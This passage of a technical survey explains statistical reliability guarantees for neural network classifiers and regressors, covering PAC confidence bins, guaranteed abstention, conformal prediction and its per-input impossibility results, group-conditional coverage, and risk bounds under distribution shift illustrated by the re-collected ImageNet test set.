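Some users want to know how far to trust an individual answer. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* sorts held-out predictions into K bins by confidence and computes a binomial confidence interval for the accuracy in each bin, with failure probability δ/K. For example, with K = 20 and δ = 1%, a bin with 950 correct predictions out of 1,000 gets an interval of about 92% to 97%. The network then outputs this interval with every answer in the bin. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K intervals contain the true accuracy of their bins.

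The range still applies only to the average over the bin, but other proofs can use it. The paper also tests the fast and slow classifiers with each bin's measured accuracy in place of its limits. This version was faster, but its error rate was 24.5%, just above the permitted 24.3%, even though measured accuracy had the lowest calibration error of the three standard methods in the paper, about 1%.

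### Guaranteed abstention in 2026

The 2017 algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to a system that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes the same approach with language models. It calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each cut-off and chooses the loosest cut-off whose limit meets the target. The method accepts any uncertainty score, but someone has to decide which answers count as right in the calibration set, the held-out examples used to choose the cut-off.

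Other recent methods aim for a weaker guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets. It has no δ, so one developer's error rate can exceed the target as long as others' are low enough to compensate. Even this guarantee is hard to prove for selective risk, as *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) explains. Loosening a cut-off adds both right and wrong answers, so the error rate among accepted answers goes up and down. The standard proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction, and without that condition the method can fail badly. Angelopoulos bounds the excess over the target by how far the cut-off moves when one example is left out. With a target of 5%, 10,000 examples and an average largest shift of 10 places in the ranking, the limit is about 5.2%. But he suggests estimating the average shift by resampling the data, and a limit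 based on that estimate is not proven.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to an earlier method called LEC. For a target of 5%, LEC takes the loosest cut-off at which the number of errors is at least 1 below 5% of the number of accepted answers. A simpler counterexample is a model that is wrong 6% of the time and whose score is unrelated to correctness, so its error rate is 6% at every cut-off. In 29% of calibration sets, the 20 highest-ranked answers are all right, which is enough for LEC to accept a cut-off that violates the target.

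The repair by Wang and colleagues starts from a cut-off already known to be safe and searches a limited number of places beyond it. The starting cut-off's safety margin offsets the risk added by the search. Suppose the target is 5%, and the starting cut-off accepts half of all questions with an error rate of 3%. With 10,000 examples, the better of their two certificates allows a search of about 105 places, raising the acceptance rate by only about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues can certify the margin from separate data with confidence 1 − δ, but the resulting guarantee is still an average over calibration sets.

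Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared such training with a calibrated confidence filter on the open language model Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, a trained selector answered more questions on average and got a smaller share of them wrong. The paper treats this as progress in choosing answers and does not claim that abstention is reliable on other datasets.

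### Errors concentrated in a rare group

A limit on selective risk is a marginal guarantee, which means it applies to the average over all accepted inputs. With a limit of 2%, a group that makes up 5% of the accepted inputs can still have an error rate of 40%. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found on five datasets that refusing inputs can make such differences worse. When they lowered the acceptance rate from 100% to 50% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the error rate fell from 35% to 25% in the worst group and from 23% to 5% in the second-worst. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, the error rate in the worst group rose as the classifier refused more images.

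Networks can be confidently wrong when they rely on a shortcut. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube in the X-ray. It may then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube yet, who most need the diagnosis. A confidence cut-off removes few of these errors. Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training networks to be similarly accurate in every group when they refuse no inputs.

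Another approach gives each group its own cut-off. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions. With a single cut-off, a moderate change in the mix of groups broke the risk limit in up to 47% of trials. With group cut-offs, two of three models showed no violations on the easier of two question sets, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder set, those two models either refused everything or still exceeded the limit in the worst group. Salem and colleagues divide δ by the number of groups, but not by the 100 cut-offs they try for each, so their stated confidence may be too high.

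Small groups may get no certificate. For an error limit of 10% with δ = 5%, a group needs 29 accepted examples without an error, or 44 if δ is divided among five groups. Both remedies also require someone to identify the groups in advance and label the examples by group.

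## Conformal intervals for a regressor and the limit on per-input guarantees

A regressor can indicate uncertainty and still give an answer by returning a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set the size of this range from errors on held-out examples, so that it contains the correct answer with a chosen probability 1 − α. This probability is called the coverage, and α is the permitted miss rate. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the operating distribution. But the guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and a 2012 theorem shows that a useful guarantee for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions.

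### Ranking the errors

The simplest method is split conformal prediction, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The developer needs a trained network f and n calibration examples not used in training.

1. Compute the absolute error Sᵢ = |Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)| on each calibration example.
2. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
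3. For a new input X, return the interval from f(X) − q to f(X) + q.

With n = 999 and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error of a network that estimates distance is 4.2 metres, the interval for an estimate of 30 metres runs from 25.8 to 34.2 metres.

The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint probability distribution. I.i.d. examples are exchangeable. The error on the new input is therefore as likely to be the smallest of all n + 1 errors as the second smallest, or any other. Leaving ties aside, each rank has probability 1/(n + 1). The interval contains the correct answer exactly when the new error is among the k smallest, so

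P( |Y − f(X)| ≤ q ) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, this is 990/1,000 = 99%. Ties can only raise the coverage. Without ties, it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) note in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, so the coverage is little more than the target requires.

Exchangeability is easier to arrange in an experiment than in use. For *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) shuffled 4,601 e-mails before dividing them into training, calibration and test sets, which made the calibration and test messages exchangeable. In use, the calibration set is collected before the new messages arrive, so the two cannot be shuffled together.

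A very small miss rate α requires a very large calibration set. The k-th smallest error exists only if k ≤ n, which requires n + 1 ≥ 1/α. Otherwise, the method sets q to infinity. For α = 10⁻⁶, the interval is infinite with fewer than 999,999 calibration examples. With exactly 999,999, q is the largest calibration error.

The half-width q is the same for every input, so if some inputs are much harder than others, the easy ones get wider intervals than they need. A developer can instead divide each error by an uncertainty estimate σ(X), such as the standard deviation that many regressors learn to output, and rank the ratios. If the 990th smallest ratio is 3.1, an input with σ = 2 metres gets a half-width of 6.2 metres, and one with σ = 0.5 metres gets 1.55 metres. The rank argument works for any score computed in the same way for every example, so the coverage guarantee still holds if σ is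 poor, but the intervals are longer than necessary.

If a monitor accepts only inputs with short intervals, 99% coverage over all inputs does not imply 99% coverage over the accepted ones. The developer can avoid this by fixing the acceptance rule in advance and calibrating only on inputs that pass it.

### Coverage with a single calibration set

The 99% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new inputs, so a single manufacturer's miss rate may be above 1%. Vovk shows how to limit it. The miss rate exceeds ε only if at most n − k of the calibration errors reach the size that the network exceeds with probability ε. For i.i.d. examples, the binomial distribution gives the probability of this. With n = 999, k = 990 and ε = 1%, it is 46%. Nearly half of all manufacturers who follow the recipe could therefore have a miss rate above 1%. Those who want 95% confidence that theirs is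 at most 1% have to use the 995th smallest error:

| Half-width, with n = 999 | Miss rate on average over calibration sets | Upper limit with δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 990th smallest error | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 995th smallest error | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Largest error | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last column contains residual risk bounds, with an ε and a δ, whereas the middle column does not.

These limits are the exact binomial limits for a test with 9, 4 and 0 failures, and Vovk notes the similarity between the two calculations. They differ only in what the developer fixes in advance, which is the tolerance τ in testing and the number of errors allowed above the limit in conformal prediction. The 995th smallest error is below 5 metres exactly when at most four of the 999 errors are 5 metres or more, so both methods certify the same networks. Conformal prediction therefore needs as much data as testing. Promising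 a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about 3 million examples, three times as many as the average guarantee requires.

Stent and Boullé (2026) apply the method to networks that predict whole functions in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*. A neural operator is a fast substitute for a numerical solver. For example, it can predict the pressure of a fluid at every point inside a porous material from the material's properties. A second network estimates the prediction's error at each point. For each calibration case, the developer divides the true error at each point by the estimated one and records the 1 − γ quantile of these ratios. With 1,000 grid points and γ = 5%, this is the 950th smallest ratio. The developer then multiplies every error estimate by λ, the k-th smallest of the recorded ratios.

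With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting band contains the true solution on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the points. Several earlier methods pooled all points of all cases, so good coverage of most cases could hide a case they missed almost completely. Stent and Boullé also show that the coverage over calibration sets follows exactly a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Under this distribution, with n = 99 and α = 1%, one calibration set in twenty leads to a miss rate above 3%. In tests on two kinds of fluid flow, their bands kept the target coverage and were consistently narrower than those from existing corrections.

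The guarantee allows the missed 5% of points to lie next to each other, perhaps where the pressure is highest. Exchangeability is less of a concern here, because researchers in this field often generate inputs at random and can draw calibration and test cases from the same generator.

### Losses other than a miss

An interval either contains the answer or misses it, but many harms vary in degree. For example, if a network marks the pixels in an image that may belong to a pedestrian, a natural loss is the share of the pedestrian's pixels that it leaves unmarked. Lowering the cut-off marks more pixels and reduces this loss. Let λ be any such setting, with larger values meaning more caution, and suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as λ grows.

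Conformal risk control chooses the smallest λ for which

( n R̂(λ) + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration examples. The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the new example. If the developer already knew the new loss, the smallest λ that keeps the average over all n + 1 examples at or below α would have an expected loss of at most α, because exchangeability makes the new example no different from the others. The method assumes the worst about the new loss, so its λ is at least as large, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss. For a loss that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the rule allows 9 misses among 999 examples at α = 1%, the same as split conformal prediction.

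Risk-controlling prediction sets provide the high-probability version. The developer computes an upper confidence limit on the risk at each λ, for example with Hoeffding's inequality, and chooses the smallest λ for which the limit is below ε at that value and all larger ones. The developer can try many values of λ without dividing δ among them because the risk never rises with λ. An unsafe choice is therefore possible only if the limit is wrong at the one value where the true risk crosses ε, which happens with probability at most δ.

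A third method, Learn then Test, drops the requirement that the loss move in one direction as λ increases. For each λ on a list chosen in advance, it tries to reject the hypothesis that the risk is above ε. The developer either divides δ among the hypotheses or tests them at the full δ in a fixed order, starting with the setting expected to be safest and stopping at the first hypothesis that is not rejected.

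An average guarantee looks better than a high-probability one on the same data because its bound is lower. If the average loss on 999 examples is 3%, the conformal risk control formula gives 3.1%, while Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 5% gives 6.9%.

In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the average kind of guarantee for language models. A model answers an open-ended question several times, and a filter removes the uncertain answers. The procedure fails if none of the sampled answers is acceptable, or if the filter removes every acceptable one. To bound the first kind of failure, they apply the formula above to the measured failure rate and report tighter limits than the exact binomial method gives. But the number of samples is fixed in advance, so the measured rate is already correct on average, and the formula adds at most 1/(n + 1) to it. With a single calibration set, the result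 can be below the true failure rate almost half the time.

The measured rates also depend heavily on what counts as acceptable. Hu and colleagues accept an answer if it is similar enough to a reference answer. With 20 samples from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the first kind of failure occurred for 0.44% of TriviaQA questions at a similarity cut-off of 0.5 and 7.57% at 0.7. The limit on the second kind of failure also assumes that the uncertainty scores of the reference answers are exchangeable with that of the best acceptable answer the model produces for a new question. Collecting the questions at random does not ensure this.

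### A group that is always missed

Marginal coverage of 99% permits a group for which every interval is wrong. Suppose unlit cyclists make up 0.5% of a distance estimator's inputs and the interval misses all of them. If it also misses 0.5% of the other inputs, the overall miss rate is

0.5% × 100% + 99.5% × 0.5% ≈ 1%

About five of the 999 calibration examples are such cyclists. The half-width is the 990th smallest error, and the errors for these cyclists are among the nine largest, so the half-width would be the same whether the network misjudged them by 10 metres or by 100.

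Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, calculates how large such a group can be. If the average miss rate is at most α, then by Markov's inequality at most a share s of the inputs can have a miss rate above α/s. With α = 1%, at most 2% of inputs can have a miss rate above 50%, and a group that is always missed can make up at most 1%. The bound assumes only the marginal guarantee.

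A second bound by Colombo is tighter if the coverage varies little from input to input. For all but a share s of the inputs, the coverage is at least

1 − α − √( V(1 − s)/s )

where V is the variance of the coverage across inputs. On CIFAR-10 with α = 5%, the estimated V was about 0.007, which gives at least 70% coverage for nine inputs in ten, compared with 50% from Markov's inequality. But V comes from an estimate of the coverage at each input, and the theorem takes a limit on the error of this estimate as given. The experiments used the average over about eight neighbouring examples. Chance variation in such a small sample would by itself produce a variance of about 0.006, so the figure of 0.007 contains little information about the network.

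### Why no method can cover every single input

A user might ask for the promised coverage at each input x separately:

P( Y is in the interval | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α

Vovk proved a limit on per-input guarantees, building on a similar result by Lei and Wasserman (2012) in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*. The result applies to any method that uses a finite number of examples and meets such a guarantee for every possible distribution and almost every input (the exceptions have a total probability of zero). Whatever the actual distribution is, the method's intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

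The proof hides a change where the data cannot reveal it.

1. Suppose that, in some region of inputs, the method usually returns intervals shorter than 100 metres.
2. Shrink the region until its probability is 10⁻⁹. This is possible because no single input in it has a positive probability. A sample of 999 examples then misses the region entirely with a probability of 99.9999%.
3. Change the correct answers inside the region, and only there, by spreading them evenly over a range of a million metres.
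4. The method almost always sees the same data as before, so it still usually returns an interval shorter than 100 metres. Such an interval contains the new answer with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the method breaks its promise for the altered distribution.
5. The same argument works for any other length in place of 100 metres. A method that keeps the promise must therefore return intervals longer than any finite limit, even if nobody has altered anything.

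For classifiers, a per-input guarantee likewise requires every class to be in the predicted set with probability at least 1 − α. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and α = 1%, the average set contains at least 990 classes. Physical limits on a regressor's answer help little. If all distances lie between 0 and 200 metres, the method must still return at least 99% of this range on average.

A digital camera can produce only a finite number of images, so each one has some chance of occurring again. The theorem exempts inputs that have such a chance because a developer could calibrate on copies of the same input. At α = 1%, that calibration requires at least 99 copies, but a car's camera will practically never record the same image twice.

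The theorem limits what a developer can guarantee for all distributions. A network's intervals may have good coverage at every input it receives, but no finite sample can prove this without further assumptions.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable: coverage of 1 − α in every possible group that makes up at least a share p of the inputs. Lowering the overall miss rate to αp is enough, because a group's miss rate is at most the overall rate divided by the group's share. They prove that no method can do essentially better in expected interval length. With α = 1% and p = 0.5%, the overall coverage has to be 99.995%. The calibration set then needs at least 19,999 examples instead of 99, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the half-width grows from 2.6 to 4.1 standard deviations.

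### Guarantees for chosen groups

The guarantee becomes practical if the developer names the groups in advance. Vovk calibrates each group separately, using only its own examples, so the rank argument applies within each group. In his e-mail experiment with a target of 5%, ordinary calibration gave average error rates of 3.64% on wanted messages and 9.06% on spam. Separate calibration gave 5.10% and 5.15%. He advises against groups with fewer than about 100 examples. For the unlit cyclists at α = 1%, the minimum is 99 examples, and collecting that many from ordinary traffic takes about 20,000 labelled examples.

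Separate calibration does not allow groups to overlap, but a single input can belong to the groups "night", "rain" and "cyclist" at once. The method of Gibbs and colleagues handles this. It starts from the fact that the coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[ g(X) · ( C − (1 − α) ) ] = 0

for every function g, where C is 1 if the interval contains the answer and 0 if it does not. No method can ensure this for all functions, so they require it only for a chosen class. If the class contains only constant functions, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. If it contains a function for each group that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside, the condition requires the right coverage in every group.

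To satisfy the condition, the method replaces the single half-width q with a function q(X) from the same class. For overlapping groups, q(X) is the sum of one number for each group containing the input. The method fits these numbers by minimising the pinball loss, which adds 1 − α for each metre by which an error exceeds q(X) and α for each metre by which it falls short. With a single number, the minimum is the (1 − α)-quantile of the errors. With several, the derivative of the loss with respect to each group's number must be zero, which happens when the share of covered examples in that group is 1 − α, apart from examples whose error equals q(X). The fit includes the new input and is repeated for every possible value of its error, so that the new example is exchangeable with the others.

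For m groups, the coverage within a group of share p is then at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most

1 − α + m / ( (n + 1)p )

With 20 groups and 9,999 examples, the excess is at most 4 percentage points for a group that makes up 5% of the inputs. For a group that makes up 0.5%, the bound is 40 points, so its intervals may be far longer than necessary, although the lower limit still holds.

The group guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues again holds on average over calibration sets. An earlier method, which fits the same kind of function without the new input, has a high-probability guarantee, but its error shrinks only as the inverse fourth root of n. In simulations with many groups and few examples, the earlier method's coverage was noticeably below the target, while that of Gibbs and colleagues' method stayed close to the target.

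If the unlit cyclists are not one of the listed groups, the intervals can miss the true value for all of them even when every listed group has 99% coverage.

### Neighbourhoods and smoothness

A patient or a driver mostly cares about coverage in cases like their own. A method could avoid naming groups by promising coverage within every neighbourhood of similar inputs that makes up at least a share p of all inputs. Lei and Wasserman divide the input space into small cells and calibrate each one separately. This works if every cell contains enough examples, but with thousands of input dimensions, almost all cells are empty.

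Using all possible round neighbourhoods instead of fixed cells does not solve this problem. Barber and colleagues measure the difficulty by the VC dimension of the neighbourhoods, which for balls in d dimensions is d + 1. They prove that if it is at least 2n + 2, a method that must work for all exchangeable data finds coverage in every neighbourhood as hard to guarantee as coverage in every group of the same size. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so with fewer than about 75,000 calibration images, restricting the guarantee to similar images does not make it easier to achieve. A developer can instead define similarity using a few numbers from inside the network, but then two images count as similar only because the network represents them similarly.

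Gibbs and colleagues also allow function classes flexible enough to single out almost any neighbourhood. They penalise complicated functions, because the intervals would otherwise be infinite. The coverage in a neighbourhood then falls short of 1 − α by an amount they can estimate from the data. In a simulated example, the estimates closely matched the measured coverage.

Other localised methods give more weight to calibration examples near the new input. Colombo compared one of these with three alternatives on four datasets. With a target of 95%, the localised method's average coverage was between 93.0% and 94.1%, lower than every other method's on each dataset. The estimated variation in coverage between inputs was no smaller on the whole, so in these tests the weighting lowered coverage without clearly making it more even.

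Further assumptions about the distribution can make per-input coverage possible. If the noise around the true value has the same distribution everywhere and the network's predictions are accurate enough, a single half-width gives nearly the same coverage at every input. Lei and Wasserman assume only that the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, and prove that the coverage at each input approaches the target as the sample grows. *Flexible distribution-free conditional predictive bands using density estimators* (2019) presents a method whose intervals also approach the shortest ones with adequate coverage at each input. Both results describe the limit of unlimited data, so they give no ε for a particular calibration set. Smoothness rules out the hidden change used in the impossibility proof, because nearby examples would reveal it. But a sample cannot confirm that the distribution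 is smooth between the sampled points, so the assumption must come from knowledge of the system.

Physical systems often provide such knowledge. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) fly a 38-gram drone on a figure-eight course past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. A network learns during the flight how the wind changes the drone's motion, and a conformal interval bounds the network's error. They update the interval ten times a second, giving more weight to recent data. The controller looks for the command closest to the intended one that keeps the drone safe for every disturbance inside the interval, so the drone flies more cautiously when the network is less accurate.

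The safety proof for the drone controller assumes that the drone's dynamics and path are Lipschitz, meaning they cannot change faster than a fixed rate. It also relies on a coverage of 1 − α for data that drift with the wind. The rank argument does not establish this coverage, because such data are not exchangeable. The coverage level also applies to only one new observation, while the controller issues 100 commands a second. If α were 1%, about 60 of the 6,000 commands in a one-minute flight would rely on an interval that does not contain the true disturbance.

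## When operating data differ from test data: the re-collected ImageNet test set

The guarantees from held-out tests, training data and conformal prediction all assume i.i.d. or exchangeable data, so they don't apply if the inputs in use are distributed differently from the examples. Even a small difference can reduce accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, and existing networks were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it.

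### The same recipe, different images

The makers of ImageNet searched the photo site Flickr for pictures of each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures that showed the class. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps, using photographs uploaded in a similar period. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class, including a few from the original test set. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. For each of the 1,000 classes, the team drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original pictures. They removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

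ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, was right on 78.3% of the 50,000 old images and 67.0% of the 10,000 new ones. Its 10,850 errors on the old images give an exact binomial limit of 22.0% on the risk, with δ = 5%. The error rate on the new images was 33.0%, and sampling error can account for only about one point of the difference. Developers had used the old images for years to compare networks, so a cautious tester might divide δ among a million candidates, but that raises the limit only to 22.7%. Both limits are calculated correctly, but they apply to images drawn from the old distribution, and the new images come from a slightly different one.

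### Why the blame fell on shift

Dividing δ does not correct for networks tuned on the test results, so reuse of the old test set could still explain the drop. Recht and colleagues argued against this by comparing many networks. Later networks followed more years of tuning on the old images, so if reuse had caused the drop, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Instead, each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet images came with 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, for which the team also built a new test set, it came with 1.7 points. The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse might have increased every network's drop by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

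More direct evidence came from two further test sets, which they drew from the same pool of Flickr candidates with stricter rules:

| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. Changing one detail of the recipe therefore changed accuracy by 14 points. This is about the same as the gap between the weakest and best of the tested convolutional networks developed after AlexNet, which made such networks popular in 2012.

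### Later explanations

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' votes. The pool of Flickr candidates contains many doubtful pictures, so a candidate with eight votes out of ten is often a doubtful picture that happened to get too many votes. The old test images had already passed one selection, so an old image with eight votes is more likely a clear picture that happened to get too few. Matching the votes thus pairs harder new images with easier old ones. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this difference, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

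The labels may account for another part of the accuracy drop. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, found that about 48% of the new images have more than one valid label, such as a desk that also holds a keyboard, compared with about 16% of the old ones. Under the usual scoring, the accuracy of the 315 networks they tested dropped by roughly 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as right, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and below 1 point for 78 networks. But different teams had relabelled the two sets. An earlier check of 1,000 images from each, which Anzaku and colleagues cite, found much closer shares, 30.0% and 34.4%, so part of the difference may come from more generous labelling of the new images. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) adds a conjecture about dates: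 all the old photographs are from before 2012, while some of the new ones are from 2012 to 2014.

Current networks lose fewer points of accuracy on the new images, but their error rates still increase by a similar factor. The more recent figures below come from *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which lists ViT-22B under a somewhat different test protocol.

| Network | Error, old images | Error, new images | Difference | Ratio |
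|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 points | 1.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 11.3 points | 1.5 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6% | 18.6% | 7.0 points | 1.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9% | 18.4% | 7.5 points | 1.7 |
| ViT-22B | 10.5% | 16.8% | 6.3 points | 1.6 |

### Two inequalities for a changed distribution

A proof about the new risk needs a limit on how much the distribution has changed. Write R_test for the risk on the distribution of the test data and R_use for the risk on the operating distribution. One measure of the change is the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The network is wrong" is such an event, so

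R_use ≤ R_test + D

The same holds for any loss between 0 and 1, because the average loss equals ∫₀¹ P(loss > t) dt, and each probability inside the integral changes by at most D.

The other common measure is the likelihood ratio w(x, y), which states how many times as common an input x with the answer y is in use as in the test data. Weighting each test case by its ratio turns one average into the other, so R_use is the average of w × loss over the test distribution. If w never exceeds B, then

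R_use ≤ B × R_test

Consider an obstacle classifier that errs on 0.5% of day images and 10.5% of night images. If 5% of the test images are night images, the risk is

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1.0%

If the car then goes to a delivery company and 40% of its images are night images, the risk is

0.60 × 0.5% + 0.40 × 10.5% = 4.5%

The network and its error rate at night are unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.35, so the first inequality gives a limit of 36%. Night images are eight times as common as before, so B is 8 and the likelihood ratio gives a limit of 8%.

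When the risk limit is low, a bound on the likelihood ratio is more useful than one on total variation. To guarantee a risk of at most 10⁻⁴ in use with a likelihood ratio bound of B = 8, the tester has to prove a risk of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ on the test distribution, which takes 240,000 failure-free trials instead of 30,000. With total variation, the distance D has to be below 10⁻⁴, no matter how many trials the tester runs.

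If the test data contain no snow, w is infinite for snow images and B gives no limit. The network could be wrong on every one of them. Total variation still limits the overall risk, since snow images can add at most their share of the inputs, but it does not limit the risk in snow. For an overall limit of 10⁻⁹, all the kinds of input missing from the test data would together have to make up less than one input in a billion.

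The inequalities also give lower bounds on D and B. ResNet-152's error rate rose by 11.3 percentage points, a factor of 1.5. Apart from sampling error, D was therefore at least 0.11 and B at least 1.5, even though the two test sets were meant to be alike. A developer who had assumed smaller values would have issued a false certificate.

### Importance weighting

If the developer knows the likelihood ratio of every test case, there is no need for the worst case. Importance weighting estimates the new risk from the old labelled data:

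R_use ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ

Suppose the obstacle classifier's test set has 20,000 images, and the classifier makes 95 errors on the 19,000 day images and 105 on the 1,000 night images. The weights are 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 by day and 0.40/0.05 = 8 at night. The estimate is (95 × 0.63 + 105 × 8)/20,000 = 4.5%, which is the correct value.

Much of this estimate now depends on 1,000 images. By a common measure of the loss in precision, (Σw)²/Σw², the 20,000 weighted images give about as much precision as 5,600 unweighted ones. The developer can prove a limit by computing a separate binomial limit for each group, using half of δ = 5% for each. These limits are about 0.61% by day and 12.6% at night, and their sum, weighted by the new shares, is 5.4%. Multiplying the overall limit by B would have given 9.0%.

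The 5.4% is valid only if the error rate within each group stays the same. In general, weights that depend only on the input require each possible answer to be as likely to be correct for a given input as before, a condition called covariate shift. Engstrom and colleagues applied importance weighting in the opposite direction, reweighting the new images to match the selection frequencies of the old ones. The 3.6 points that remained after this correction are an example of what weighting by a single feature can miss.

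Developers can't calculate the weights for whole images directly, so they estimate them by training a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns an image a probability c of being new, the weight is c/(1 − c). Any error in c carries over to the estimated risk, and the CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues shows how large that error can be. They trained such classifiers on their old and new test images, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The resulting weights would be close to 1 for most images, so the estimated risk would barely change, yet typical networks lost about 8 points of accuracy on the new images.

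These two results are consistent. A drop of 8 points requires a total variation distance of at least 0.08. At that distance, even the best possible classifier that saw both images and labels might recognise the newer example only (1 + 0.08)/2 = 54% of the time. A harmful shift can therefore be almost undetectable from the data.

### Bounds over a neighbourhood

A developer who can't name the future distribution might still assume that it is close to the test distribution. The bound is then the highest risk over every distribution in that neighbourhood. For total variation and likelihood ratios, the two inequalities already give this worst case. If the developer measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence ρ of the operating distribution from the test distribution, the worst case follows from the same function kl that appears in PAC-Bayes bounds:

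kl( R_use ‖ R_test ) ≤ ρ

In the example with more night driving, ρ is 0.56, and a risk of 1% on the test distribution gives a limit of 24%.

The bound rises most, relative to the test risk, when that risk is low. Raising the share of night images from 5% to 17% gives a divergence of about 0.1. For a network with a test risk of 10⁻⁵, a neighbourhood of that radius allows a risk of 1.6%, which is 1,600 times as high. The bound is this high because the proof must also cover distributions that concentrate on exactly the rare inputs the network gets wrong. A smaller radius lowers the bound, but the old test data contain no information about which radius is right.

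### Why unlabelled new data cannot settle the risk

Without further assumptions, a developer cannot prove a risk limit from old labelled images and new unlabelled ones. Such a proof would be useful because new inputs are usually easy to record, but labelling them correctly takes much more work.

1. Suppose the new images show snow and the old ones don't.
2. In one possible world, the network's answer is right for every snow image, so its risk on them is 0.
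3. In another, the images are the same but the network's answer is wrong for every one of them, so its risk is 100%.
4. The old labelled images and the new unlabelled ones are identical in both worlds, so any method gives the same limit in both.
5. A limit that is valid in the second world has to be 100%.

More unlabelled images can't distinguish the two worlds, because the images are the same in both. If the new images overlap with the old ones, assuming covariate shift rules out the second world and makes importance weighting possible. But that assumption is about correct answers that nobody has collected.

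The reply by Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, is that the second world is needlessly hostile. The correct answers were not chosen to make this particular network fail. Their method trains a critic, another classifier that should agree with the network f on old images and disagree with it on new ones. For any classifier h, the disagreement discrepancy is

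Δ(f, h) = P_use( f ≠ h ) − P_test( f ≠ h )

Measuring it takes no labels. If h always gave the correct answer, Δ would be exactly the increase in the network's risk. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the critic h′ they find has at least as large a discrepancy as the correct answers do. Then, apart from sampling error,

R_use ≤ R_test + Δ(f, h′)

For example, if a network has a test risk of 1% and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of old images and 12% of new ones, the limit is 1% + (12% − 1%) = 12%.

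The usefulness of this limit depends on which critics are allowed. If a critic could be any function, one would agree with the network on every old image and disagree on every snow image, and the limit would be 100% again. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore search a restricted class of classifiers. They assume that this class includes functions close to the correct answers, and cite evidence for this. They also assume that training finds a good enough critic. Unlabelled data cannot confirm either assumption for a new environment, which is why the title includes the word "almost".

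### Monitoring the risk after release

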